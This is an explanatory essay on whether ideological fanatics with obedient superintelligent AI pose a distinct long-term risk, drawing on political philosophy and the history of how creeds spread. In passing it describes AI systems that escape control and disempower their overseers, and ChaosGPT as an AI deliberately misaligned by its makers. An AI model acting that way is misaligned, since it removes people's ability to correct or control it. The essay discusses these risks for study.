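# Expansionist ideologies and universalizing value systems as a risk from advanced AI

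## The argument and the background it needs

A universalizing value system is a set of values that its holders think should govern how everyone lives, including people who reject it. Examples include missionary religions, revolutionary communism and the doctrine of universal human rights. Some people who hold such values are also expansionist, meaning they aim to bring more people, territory or resources under their values or their rule. A few philosophers, economists and researchers on long-term risk have asked what such people might do with very powerful AI, and whether the damage could last longer than any past tyranny did.

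*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case set in 2040. The leader of a theocratic state gains access to an AI far more capable than any human. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and sponsored terrorist organizations around the world. His lifelong choices suggest that he values enforcing his own reading of his religion above everything else. Suppose he also believes that the whole world must live by it. The AI works out what he wants and helps him get it. It does not deceive him and has no hidden goals.

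### The AI terms

The AI in this case is superintelligent, meaning it far outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. It is also intent-aligned. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is intent-aligned when it is "trying to do what you want it to do". An AI that buys apples because it wrongly believes its user wants them still meets this definition, because it is trying to do what the user wants. So does an AI that helps its user do something monstrous, since the definition doesn't require the user's wishes to be good.

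A lot then depends on who "you" refers to. In Christiano's example of misalignment, an AI wants a future full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish, so "you" means humanity as a whole. Real systems answer to a more specific principal (the person or group whose wishes an AI serves), which could be a company, a government or, as in the 2040 case, one man.

Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly. Building on a longer list by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, Althaus and colleagues sort the possible targets into three groups. An AI might follow what its principal wants right now, or what he would want if he learned more, thought longer and became more like the person he wishes to be. Or its builders might train it on principles that do not depend on any particular user. The first target is dangerous when the principal is the theocrat. The second, his idealized preferences, might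 be safer, but if he wishes above all to be more devout, idealizing them may not make them any gentler. Fixed principles help if reasonable people choose them, but the theocrat would presumably train the AI on his scripture.

The remaining term is a decisive lead, an advantage in technology so large that its owner can stop every rival from catching up. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, thought that a breakthrough in AI could produce one. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a toy model to show how a modest head start might grow that large. In the model, an economy at time t has size e^(t^n), and country A is ahead of country B on this curve by a fixed amount of time c. The ratio of A's economy to B's is then e^((t+c)^n − t^n). When n = 1, both economies grow exponentially and the ratio stays at e^c. When n is greater than 1, the growth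 rate keeps rising, as it might once AI and robots can build more AI and robots, and the ratio rises too. With n = 2 and c = 1, A's economy is about 20 times the size of B's at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. A's growing lead in this model comes only from starting earlier, not from better policies or engineers.

The model leaves out B's possible responses, such as stealing A's technology or attacking its data centers. There is also some reason to doubt that anyone will get so far ahead. Althaus and colleagues cite a forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus that gives a 74% chance that advanced AI will arrive in a world with several powers rather than one. But the worry does not depend on a decisive lead over the whole world, which is the extreme case. Althaus and colleagues think fanatics who permanently held even 1% of the resources a future civilization could reach might cause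 suffering on an astronomical scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of "grand challenges" that advanced AI would bring likewise includes a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources.

### The five premises

With these terms, the argument runs as follows. The titles after each premise are the later sections that test it.

1. Some actors hold values meant for everyone. ("What makes a value system universalizing or expansionist"; "How universal creeds have spread and what stopped them")
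2. Advanced AI could give a few people power that once needed millions of willing helpers. ("What AI changes for an actor with universal aims")
3. Such values resist bargaining and revision. ("Bargaining when values are not negotiable" and "Dividing resources and competing for them" on bargaining; "Whether reflection would soften such values" on revision)
4. Whoever won with such values could make the result permanent. ("How values could be made permanent")
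5. So these actors pose a distinct danger, even if AI does exactly what they tell it. ("Whether ideology or unequal power does the harm"; "The long reflection and who may take part"; "What the argument supports and what stays open")

Hardly anyone would dispute that some people hold values meant for everyone, but that description covers many different people. Martin Luther King Jr. had strong moral convictions about how a whole society should live, yet Althaus and colleagues use him as their example of someone who was not a fanatic, because he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence. They are concerned with a narrower group, ideological fanatics, who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil camps, and are willing to use any means. The later premises look strong for fanatics but much weaker for someone who merely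 thinks that every adult on Earth should have a vote.

The claim about willing helpers rests on the fact, which MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, that even dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings. Those supporters can desert or overthrow them. Robot soldiers and AI officials designed for total loyalty would remove that check. Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to stay in power, and that most of it served to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants. A ruler served by machines would have no practical need to change people in this way. Whether he did so anyway would depend on his values, and a ruler who wants all of humanity to live by one creed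 has a motive that an ordinary kleptocrat lacks.

Resistance to bargaining and resistance to revision are separate traits, and they do damage at different points. Other states can often settle with a greedy ruler by offering money, safety or recognition. That is harder with a ruler who regards compromise as a betrayal of the sacred, so a dispute with him is more likely to end in war or submission. Resistance to revision matters more after he has won, because a ruler who could still change his mind might correct some of his errors. A ruler could have either trait without the other. He might sign a truce for tactical reasons without ever doubting his creed, or he might refuse every deal and later lose his faith.

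The argument departs furthest from experience in its claim of permanence. The worst regimes of the last century were short-lived, or at least became milder. Writing on Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that the Soviet Union greatly reduced its internal killing after Stalin died, that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao, and that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years. For Caplan, the deep question was whether this brevity was inherent or accidental. If it was inherent, totalitarianism probably does not belong among global catastrophic risks, but if it was luck, and future rulers could learn to solve the problem of succession, totalitarianism is among the most important of those risks. AI bears directly on this question because a regime could keep copying a loyal AI, unchanged, for as long as it had computers to run it on.

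The conclusion goes against what MacAskill and Moorhouse describe as a common view among people who expect superintelligent AI. On that view, the future depends entirely on alignment. Either we fail at it and lose control forever, or we succeed and then have AI solve the rest of our problems. In the 2040 case, the engineers succeeded at alignment. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has called a world of highly capable AIs doing exactly what humans want "very scary". Althaus quotes the interview in an earlier post, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. Karnofsky saw no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after becoming all-powerful. He also expected some people to build AI to promote their religion without wanting it to help them question that religion.

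The word "distinct" in the conclusion needs the most defense. It is fairly easy to show that intent alignment does not remove the danger, since the theocrat's AI is aligned by assumption, but it is harder to show that his creed adds much to the danger. A vain or cruel dictator with no creed could do terrible things with the same AI, and someone might reasonably conclude that the problem is letting any single person have that much power. If so, the remedy is to keep power spread out, which does not require examining anyone's beliefs.

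### How the danger differs from rogue AI, crime and terrorism

The usual worry about AI escaping control, as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe it, is that systems able to outsmart people, with goals of their own that conflict with human interests, may prefer to be in charge and so disempower the humans trying to control them. Research on controlling AI addresses that problem directly, but it also helps the theocrat, because it makes his AI more dependable.

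The bad outcomes also differ in kind. A paperclip-making AI is indifferent to people, who are just in its way, while a fanatical ruler cares a great deal about what they believe and deserve. He may think it morally good to make wrongdoers suffer, and Althaus notes in an earlier post that "wrongdoers" may mean everyone outside the faith, and so most of humanity. This is why Althaus and colleagues suspect that the very worst futures would come from fanatics misusing obedient AI rather than from AI that disobeys. They are comparing how bad these futures would be, not how likely they are, and they think fanaticism is more likely to die out completely than to conquer the world.

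The two dangers overlap in places. Developers with fanatical values might pass them on to an AI and later lose control of it. People may also misalign an AI on purpose, as the creators of a program called ChaosGPT tried to do shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Criminals are easier to distinguish from the theocrat, because most want money and need a working society to take it from. Terrorists can be far more destructive. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that, without very substantial preparation against it, a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth. The theocrat differs from terrorists in that he means to govern the survivors. Some groups also fit both categories. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to start a global pandemic in order to "redeem" humanity, was both a terrorist group and a fanatical movement.

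Defenses against terrorists may even help the theocrat. Better surveillance could help a government find someone building a bioweapon, but the same surveillance could equally expose dissenters. International cooperation carries a similar risk. Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that overblown fears of doomsday could become the rationale for a world government, and that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider whether unification is the greater threat. That risk is hard to weigh against the danger of an engineered plague, but someone who worries about both cannot assume that more state power always makes people safer.

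### Where the idea comes from

In a 2005 note based on remarks he had published in 2002, Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, and observed that a bad one would have no healthier neighbors to invade it, overtake it or inspire its reformers. Caplan, in a chapter he later quoted on Econlib, estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counted an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the collapse of civilization. The EA Forum summarizes his three kinds of dystopia as those wanted by none, some or most of the people living in them. The same year, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann focused on leaders' personalities, and imagined a Hitler or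 Stalin with aligned AI and the technology to upload his mind and never die. In February 2026, Althaus and colleagues shifted the focus from personality to belief, partly because many fanatics are sincere and willing to die for their cause, whereas malevolent people are generally self-interested.

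## What makes a value system universalizing or expansionist

Holders of a universalizing value system believe their values apply to everyone, and they also want other people to live by them. The belief alone is not a sign of danger, because nearly all moral views are meant for everyone. Someone who thinks murder is wrong, for example, thinks it is wrong whoever commits it. The British philosopher R. M. Hare took this to be part of the logic of moral words. In his view, anyone who says that a person ought to do something must say the same about anyone else in a relevantly similar position, including themselves.

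In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick sorted utopians by what they would do about people who disagree. An imperialistic utopian is ready to force everyone into one pattern of community. A missionary utopian hopes to persuade everyone to adopt it but will not force them. An existential utopian only wants the pattern to exist somewhere, so that those who like it can live by it. Only the first two hold universalizing values, since they want everyone to live by the same pattern.

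Nozick used the distinction to defend his proposal for a "framework" in which people may found, join and leave communities, and nobody may impose a community on others. The communities could be strict, banning books or regulating sex. Existential utopians can support the framework wholeheartedly, and missionaries can accept it because they want people to convert freely. Imperialists will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them.

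In a footnote, Nozick considered a utopian who would never accept his framework. This person thinks that his pattern is best for everyone, including corrupt people, that corrupt people will never choose it, and that there is no way to get from the people we have now to uncorrupted ones. If these beliefs are true, someone will have to impose the pattern forever. A missionary who gave up on persuasion could reach the same position without changing his mind about what is good. Nozick replied that such people are so obviously fallible that few would give them the dictatorial powers they need, but this reply works only while they need others to grant them those powers.

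### Preferences about other people's lives

Missionaries and imperialists both have what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), called external preferences, which are about what other people get or do, as opposed to personal preferences about what one gets or does oneself. If a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theater, a swimmer who votes for the pool has a personal preference, while a neighbor who never swims but votes for the pool because he thinks the theater is immoral has an external one. Dworkin thought that a government that counts both kinds fails to treat its citizens as equals, since the theatergoers then lose partly because others disapprove of their way of life. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that excluding external preferences would also exclude generous ones, such as a straight person's wish that gay people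 be free to live as they like.

So external preferences aren't bad in themselves, but they can cause trouble even between people who would never hurt each other. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He started from the idea that some choices, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, should be yours alone, even if a majority feels strongly about them. He required only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one private matter. He then added the Pareto principle, that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. No rule for ranking outcomes can always meet both requirements.

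In Sen's example, two men called Prude and Lewd have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. They rank the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as follows:

- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but, as Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) puts his motive, he would love even more to see Prude forced to. A planner who wants to respect both liberty and unanimity would then reason like this:

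1. "Nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" differ only in what Prude does, so Prude decides. Society must rank "nobody" above "Prude".
2. "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Lewd does, so Lewd decides. Society must rank "Lewd" above "nobody".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". Society must rank "Prude" above "Lewd".

The rankings form a cycle, as an article on Econlib also shows, so no outcome is best. If Lewd reads the book, both men would have preferred another outcome. If Prude reads it, the planner has overridden Prude's liberty, and if nobody reads it, the planner has overridden Lewd's.

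The same problem can arise when two people don't want the same object. Suppose one person has the final say between x and y, and another between z and w. The first ranks the options w, x, y, z from best to worst, and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. Their private choices put x above y and z above w. Both prefer y to z and w to x, so respecting their unanimous preferences again creates a cycle, with x above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x.

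If we remove the external preferences from the book example, the circle disappears. Prude then cares only about not having to read the book, and Lewd only about getting to read it, so both get what they want when Lewd reads it. Neither man was a fanatic. Lewd was broad-minded, but he was as much of a meddler as Prude, since his strongest preference was about what Prude read.

This conflict can be resolved, but each solution has a drawback. The men could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't, which both prefer to Lewd reading it. But once Prude had the book, he would prefer not to read it, so someone would have to watch him. A liberal in the tradition of John Stuart Mill might instead apply the unanimity rule only to the choice of a code of rights, then let people use their rights as they like. This protects liberty but sometimes leads to an outcome that everyone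 likes less than another available one.

Prude and Lewd are at least bargaining over their own satisfactions, but the fanatic Hare described in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) puts his ideal above everyone's interests, including his own. Hare imagined a Nazi being told that he was of Jewish descent himself. Most people who want to exterminate a group would then give up the principle, because they could not sincerely say "then kill me and my family too". The fanatic can say it, so he passes the consistency test that an ordinary bigot fails. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that a fanatic who weighed everyone's preferences impartially could keep his ideal only if his desire for it were stronger than all his victims' desires combined, which Hare thought does not happen in practice. That may be true, but the argument only works on a fanatic who agrees to weigh preferences impartially.

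### Four dimensions

Nozick's three kinds of utopian differ in whom they want their utopia to include and in what they would do to bring people in. It also matters whether they could revise their values, and how much territory or how many resources they want. Each of these four things can vary independently of the others.

Value systems differ in whom they cover and in how much of each person's life they govern. A creed may govern people whom it will never admit as members. A ban on torture applies to everybody but regulates only a small part of life, whereas a monastery's rule regulates the whole day of a few dozen monks. Nozick wrote of people who want a "doubly total" relationship, one that takes in everybody and every aspect of their lives.

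The means of spreading values range from setting an example to mass murder. Most value systems fall between these extremes, because even very tolerant states use the law to make parents educate their children. Whether holders can revise their values depends on whether any argument, vote or event could lead to a change, and on who decides. If a dictator can rewrite the official doctrine overnight, the doctrine is changeable, but nobody else can change it without his consent.

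Some people want a fixed amount of territory and resources, and others always want more. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that China's and Russia's ambitions might be satiable because they focus on lands to which the two states claim a historical right, though Althaus and his co-authors aren't sure that either state would stop there. A believer who wants as many souls saved as possible has no such stopping point, and neither does a utilitarian who wants as many happy minds as possible.

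A conqueror can be expansionist without holding values meant for everyone. The Mongol khans, for example, conquered an enormous empire but left their subjects' religions mostly alone. A monk who prays for the conversion of the world, and does nothing else to bring it about, holds universalizing values but is hardly expansionist.

### The fanatical triad and its neighbors

Althaus and colleagues put hatred at the center of their account of ideological fanaticism, but none of the four dimensions includes it. They call their three marks of fanaticism the "fanatical triad".

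A fanatic is certain about morals as well as facts. His certainty rests on one authority that he thinks cannot be wrong, such as a holy book, a party or a leader, so he comes to see doubt as wicked. Rudolf Hess declared that the Führer was always right, and the Khmer Rouge had a slogan that the organization could not make mistakes. Manichean tribalism, the division of people into good and evil camps, combines total devotion to one's own side with hatred of an enemy. The enemy can include people who agree with the fanatic about nearly everything. Stalin had Trotskyists shot, and the Islamic State murdered Muslims for insufficient piety. The willingness to use any means sometimes turns into pride in cruelty. Islamic State fighters filmed themselves burning prisoners alive and distributed the footage.

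People can have each mark to a different degree, and the authors think the worst danger requires a lot of all three. They imagine a "Bayesian Nazi" who adjusts his Nazi views to the evidence and so might one day be talked out of them. They also think someone who hates but will not use violence is not much of a threat. Their third claim, that nobody has a motive for mass harm without Manichean hatred, is too strong. Their own list of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 includes King Leopold's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed.

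Totalitarianism overlaps heavily with fanaticism. By one count, almost 80% of the deaths caused by fanatical actors since 1800 occurred under totalitarian regimes. But fanaticism is a state of mind, and it can develop years before a totalitarian regime, in which a ruler or party adds complete ideological control, mass mobilization and the destruction of private life to ordinary authoritarian rule. Hitler showed all three marks of fanaticism in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, and Lenin called for a "bloody war of extermination" in 1906, eleven years before he took power.

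Malevolence is also distinct from fanaticism. The serial killer Ted Bundy was malevolent but had no cause. Psychopaths and sadists may be drawn to a creed that excuses what they already enjoy, and the leaders of fanatical movements usually have such traits, but many of their followers are ordinary people looking for meaning. Althaus and colleagues suspect that malevolent people are easier to buy off because they are self-interested. They also note that many people with malevolent traits wish they didn't have them, whereas fanatics are more likely to approve of what they are, which makes them similar to Hare's fanatic. They concede that fanatics are, in one narrow sense, more consistent than other people, who tend to hold alarming beliefs but fail to act on them.

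### Five hard cases

The cases below are hard because each has some of the worrying features without the others.

| Case | Whom the values cover | Means | Revision | Territory or resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Everyone, in parts of life | Treaties, courts, sanctions, occasionally war | By argument and treaty | None as such |
| Abolitionism | Everyone, on one question | From petitions to war | Very little on the main point | None as such |
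| Nazism | Everyone, with a rank for each race | Any | By the leader only | A vast eastern empire |
| Juche | North Koreans, in all of life | Any | By the ruler only | Korea at most |
| The Amish | Members, in most of life | Upbringing, example, shunning | Slowly, by each congregation | Farmland for growing families |

Human rights are universalizing, since their supporters apply them to governments that reject them. Althaus and colleagues reply that holding human rights sacred is much less dangerous than holding obedience to a long list of dogmas sacred, because a government can respect human rights just by not killing or torturing people. That leaves room for most other ways of life. Governments also trade these rights off against other goals in practice, for instance when they negotiate over hostages. The reply is convincing for a short list of rights, but a long list rules out many ways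 people have actually lived. The Universal Declaration of 1948, for example, includes the right to change one's religion and the equal rights of husband and wife, and Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote partly for those reasons.

Abolitionists wanted to end slavery everywhere, and many were certain, uncompromising and ready to use force. The British navy seized about 1,600 slave ships between 1808 and 1860. Britain also bombarded Lagos in 1851 in the name of ending the slave trade and annexed it ten years later, so a good universal cause can serve an expansionist state. John Brown, who believed that God had chosen him to destroy slavery, led a party that dragged five pro-slavery settlers from their homes in Kansas and killed them. Brown was right about slavery, but he arguably had all three traits in the triad.

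Slaveholders complained that abolitionists were meddling in other people's domestic affairs, much as Prude meddled in Lewd's reading. But a slaveholder's way of life, unlike Lewd's reading, was something he did to other people. Whether a preference counts as meddling therefore depends on who counts as a person, which is often what the two sides dispute. Under a definition that treats every external preference as a danger sign, the slaveholders' complaint would have been justified. Hare's test works better here because an abolitionist could imagine himself enslaved and still hold his principle, while most slaveholders could not hold theirs.

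Nazism was expansionist without seeking converts. Under the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, a man with three Jewish grandparents was a Jew even if he was a practicing Christian. Yet the Nazis meant to impose their racial order on the people it excluded, and they planned to expel, enslave or starve tens of millions of Slavs in Eastern Europe. Nazism was therefore universalizing in whom it governed, even though the people it excluded could not join. This is arguably worse than a missionary creed, whose victims can at least convert.

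Juche, the doctrine of self-reliance that Kim Il Sung developed in North Korea, governs the whole of life for about 26 million people but demands little from anyone else. The state indoctrinates its people from early childhood and terrorizes them with prison camps. It paid for Juche study groups abroad in the 1970s, but it has shown no serious interest in making people in other countries live by the doctrine, and at the end of 2023 Kim Jong Un even gave up the official goal of reunifying Korea. A regime can therefore be fanatical without being universalizing. Such regimes are still a concern for anyone worried about what fanatics might do with even a small share of the future's resources.

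The Amish population roughly doubles every twenty years, nearly all of it through large families that mostly keep their children in the faith. The Amish are existential utopians, not expansionists, because they don't aim to bring the world under their rules. But a community that uses no force on outsiders can still decide a good deal for its next generation, which is awkward for Nozick's framework because it relies on people choosing their community. Although the Amish wait to baptize members until they are old enough to choose, in 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because hardly anyone had asked the children.

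### Whether the label spares its authors' own side

People may reserve the word "fanatic" for others. The three states that Althaus and colleagues call clearly fanatical, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, are all on poor terms with the United States. Liberals tend to blame communism for atrocities committed by communists, but they often describe crimes such as the anti-communist killings of the Cold War as lapses from liberal principle. Communists can likewise excuse Stalin's crimes as lapses from communist principle.

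The authors may be counting some people as fanatics merely for holding universalizing beliefs. They estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people are ideological fanatics, and say they use support for ideological violence as the best proxy. For Muslims, they cite surveys on the death penalty for leaving Islam, which do measure support for violence. For American Christians, they cite surveys on whether God has called Christians to "exercise dominion" over society and whether the Bible should greatly influence the law. People can answer yes to both without supporting violence. By that standard, believing that human rights should greatly influence the law would also be evidence of fanaticism.

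However, the same survey work puts tens of millions of Americans on the list, and the authors say that some of the worst atrocities took place in Western, educated and industrialized societies. They also left out both the famines of British India, which liberal laissez-faire doctrine made worse, and the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, because they judged that neither government killed on purpose.

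Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to defend longtermism, makes a sharper version of the charge. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In the 2023 Truthdig article *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres argues that any worldview is dangerous if it combines a utopia of nearly infinite value with broadly utilitarian reasoning, because its believers could justify almost anything to protect the utopia. Torres now uses the acronym "TESCREALism" for a group of overlapping views that includes transhumanism and longtermism.

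Torres borrows an example from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. In it, the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon that has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity, but nobody knows who or where he is. Suppose the future could hold 10^16 human lives, which Nick Bostrom has used as a low estimate. Removing the risk would save 10^10 lives in expectation, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. A president who acted on this calculation would destroy the whole country with nuclear weapons.

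This president hates nobody and isn't certain that the lunatic will succeed. He lacks at least one feature of the triad, and perhaps two, yet he would still kill over 80 million people. The example shows a gap in the triad as well as a danger in longtermism, because someone who accepts any means and sees an unlimited prize can be this dangerous without having an enemy. Longtermists can answer that hardly any of them accept the arithmetic as a complete guide to action. Bostrom called his own principle of reducing existential risk a rule of thumb at best, and Toby Ord tells readers of *The precipice* not to break ordinary moral rules for the sake of the future. The protection comes from these constraints rather than from the goal, so it depends on people's willingness to keep them when the stakes look enormous.

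Torres thinks that willingness is already failing. Torres's main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who called in *Time* for a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing dangerous AI, even at the risk of nuclear war. Torres concludes that Yudkowsky would let more than eight billion people die for the sake of one day reaching the stars. That isn't quite fair, because Yudkowsky expects such an AI to kill everyone, so he is weighing nuclear war against extinction. But this defense is limited, since an inquisitor who burned a heretic to save a town from hell was also acting on a belief about consequences. If a mistaken forecast can lead people to do the same harm as a mistaken creed, certainty about forecasts needs as much scrutiny as certainty about morals. In Truthdig, Torres also quotes notes from a 2022 AI safety workshop that list killing all AI researchers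 as a "strategy", but admits that it isn't clear how serious anyone was.

Althaus and colleagues partly agree with the worry. In a note explaining why they would rather promote classical liberalism than effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, they write that effective altruism "may even run the risk of becoming fanatical itself", as they think almost any ideology can. They worry less about radical negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, because there are probably fewer than a thousand of them and prominent ones emphasize compromise. That small number is limited reassurance, because with advanced AI a handful of people may be enough to pose a risk, and people with views close to longtermism are far more common in AI companies than in the general population.

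Liberalism's best reply starts by accepting the label, because liberals do think that everyone should live under certain rules, including people who despise those rules. Even Nozick's framework shuts out anyone who wants to dominate others, and he said of the imperialists that "you can't satisfy everybody". Liberals can say that their rules leave people free to decide most of how they live, and that elections, courts and a free press give others a way to correct liberals. But how much freedom people have, and how much power to correct, are matters of degree and depend on whom liberals consider ready for liberty. Mill, who had spent most of his career working for the company that ruled India, made an exception in *On Liberty* (1859) for "barbarians", whom he thought a despot could rightly govern for their own improvement.

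## How universal creeds have spread and what stopped them

No creed has governed the whole world, although believers have tried for centuries to spread several of them. Christianity is the largest, and fewer than a third of people today are Christians. Believers have spread their creeds through friendship, conquest, ultimatums and revolution, and each method depended on many people who could refuse to help.

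### Growth through friends and family

Early Christians had no army and, for nearly three centuries, no government on their side. Many historians assumed that only mass conversions could account for their numbers. The sociologist Rodney Stark argued in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) that steady growth would have been enough. He assumed 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and growth of 40% per decade. Liberal Pastor's *The Growth of Christianity* (2006) quotes his results as 7,530 Christians in the year 100, 217,795 in 200 and 6,299,832 in 300. Some historians had tentatively estimated that 10% of the Roman Empire was Christian in 300, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out would be about 6 million people.

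Growth of 40% per decade is only about 3.4% per year, so a congregation of thirty had to gain one person a year, besides replacing members who died or left. Stark thought Christians had converted their friends, relatives and neighbors. He and a colleague, John Lofland, had seen a similar pattern in the 1960s, when they followed an early group of Unification Church members in California and found that people mostly joined once they had closer ties to members than to outsiders.

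Stark's figures are far less exact than they look. Ehrman, a New Testament scholar, reports in *How Fast Did Early Christianity Grow* that specialists found numerous flaws in Stark's book, especially in his use of ancient sources. Those sources exaggerate. The Book of Acts has some 8,000 Jews in Jerusalem converting within a couple of months, which Ehrman says can't be right. But Ehrman kept Stark's method and changed the inputs. If about 20 of Jesus' followers came to believe in the resurrection, and there were 6 million Christians in 312, Ehrman calculates that growth must have averaged 56% per decade. That is about 4.5% per year, so a starting number fifty times smaller than Stark's doesn't change the estimated growth rate much.

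The arithmetic still can't show that growth was steady, because it joins two guesses with a smooth curve. In *Stark Statistics and Early Church*, Guffey (2009) considers the curve plausible and notes that it closely fits projections from Christian inscriptions in Rome. But he doubts that it adds much to what we already knew.

Stark concluded that Constantine, the first emperor to convert, joined a movement that was already winning. He estimated that there were nearly 9 million Christians by 312. At the same growth rate they would have outnumbered the empire's entire population by 370, so growth had to slow at some point. By then Christians also had the state's help. Theodosius I made Christianity the official religion in 380 and had banned pagan sacrifice by 392. Christians had believed all along that their message was for everyone, and some of them could now enforce it. In Nozick's terms,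 a missionary creed had become an imperialistic one within eighty years of Constantine's conversion.

### Conquest and slow conversion

Arab armies took Egypt in 641 and most of Iran within about another decade, but their new subjects were slow to convert to Islam. The historian Richard Bulliet estimated the pace in *Conversion to Islam in the medieval period*, using medieval biographical dictionaries that list the ancestors of scholars and other notable men. He assumed that a family converted in the generation when its names changed from Persian to Muslim ones, and he estimated when that generation lived. The dates form an S-shaped curve, like the ones economists draw for the spread of a new technology.

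According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, the conversion curve for Iran suggests that conversion to Islam was limited before 750 and increased rapidly under the Abbasid caliphs, who took power that year, and that at least 80% of the population was Muslim by about 950. First Things' *Islam and Conversion* cites Stark's reading of the same research, that it took more than two centuries for half the population to convert in Syria, Iran, North Africa and Spain.

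Even these dates may be too early. The men in the dictionaries lived mostly in cities, and *The Long Shadow of Sasanian Christianity* recounts that Bulliet later decided the countryside had lagged so far behind that his dates for Iran might be off by up to a century. For Muslim Spain he had only 154 family trees. Families that never converted left no trace in this kind of record, so the curve shows when eventual converts converted but doesn't directly show what share of the whole population was Muslim.

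Taxes gave people a reason to convert. In Egypt, non-Muslim men paid a poll tax, and most Egyptians stayed Christian for more than two centuries after the Arab conquest (Cromwell 2018, *An Angry Tax Man*). A man could escape the tax by converting, but he had to declare his new faith before the Arab authorities, adopt an Arabic name and become the client of an Arab patron (Broadstreet, *Identity Taxation*). The tax took a larger share of a poor man's income than of a rich man's. Saleh's *On the Road to Heaven* found that districts with high taxes between 641 and 1100 had relatively fewer Copts (Egyptian Christians) in the mid-nineteenth century, and that the Copts there were further ahead of their Muslim neighbors in social status. This is consistent with poor Copts converting to avoid the tax and richer ones paying it to stay Christian.

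Rulers had a financial reason to discourage conversion, since every convert cost them tax revenue. Saleh and Tirole, in *Taxing Identity* (2018), model this as a choice between exploiting people's attachment to their identity and inducing them to give it up, and find that the Egyptian evidence broadly fits. The caliph Umar II, who ruled from 717 to 720, reportedly told an official worried about lost revenue that God had sent Muhammad to guide people, not to collect taxes. Other rulers were less willing to give up the money. Their need for it protected unbelievers, because a state that depended on taxes from Christians could hardly afford to convert them all at once, let alone kill them.

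### Submission by ultimatum

Spanish conquerors in the Americas demanded submission before they had converted anyone. From 1513 the Crown required expeditions to read out the Requerimiento before making war. It stated that God had put Saint Peter and his successors in charge of all humanity, that a pope had given these lands to Spain, and that the listeners must therefore accept the Church and the Spanish monarchs as their superiors. According to the translation in Teaching Legal History's *El Requerimiento*, people who agreed would keep their families and lands and nobody would force them to become Christians, while people who refused would face war and slavery. The translation in Macmillan's *King Ferdinand Of Spain* ends by telling them that "the deaths and losses which shall accrue from this are your fault".

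Few listeners had a real choice. Spaniards often read the Requerimiento only in Spanish, and World History Encyclopedia's *Spanish Requirement* describes how a friar or notary might read it across a battlefield, out of range of missiles and too far away to be heard. The Early Caribbean Digital Archive's *What Did El Requerimiento Say?* treats it as more a ceremonial object that justified Spanish brutality than a legal document. Even listeners who understood it could not hold a captain to his promises, and colonists forced many peoples who had submitted to work for them.

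The Crown's lawyers wrote the text partly for a Spanish audience. Dominican friars on Hispaniola had denounced the colonists' cruelty, and King Ferdinand wanted to know that his wars were just. Christian scruples led the conquerors to justify themselves, but in this case the justification made the conquest easier.

### Revolution for export

On November 19, 1792, France's revolutionary assembly, the National Convention, promised "fraternity and assistance" to all peoples who wanted to recover their liberty. France was already at war with Austria and Prussia, and its armies had just entered Belgium. On December 15 the Convention told its generals to abolish nobility and feudal dues wherever they went, and declared that it would treat any people that refused liberty and equality as an enemy. The offer of help had become an ultimatum similar to the Spanish one. Robespierre had warned earlier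 that year that nobody loves armed missionaries. In April 1793, with the war going badly, the Convention renounced interference in other countries' governments, but French armies went back to setting up republics abroad once they were winning.

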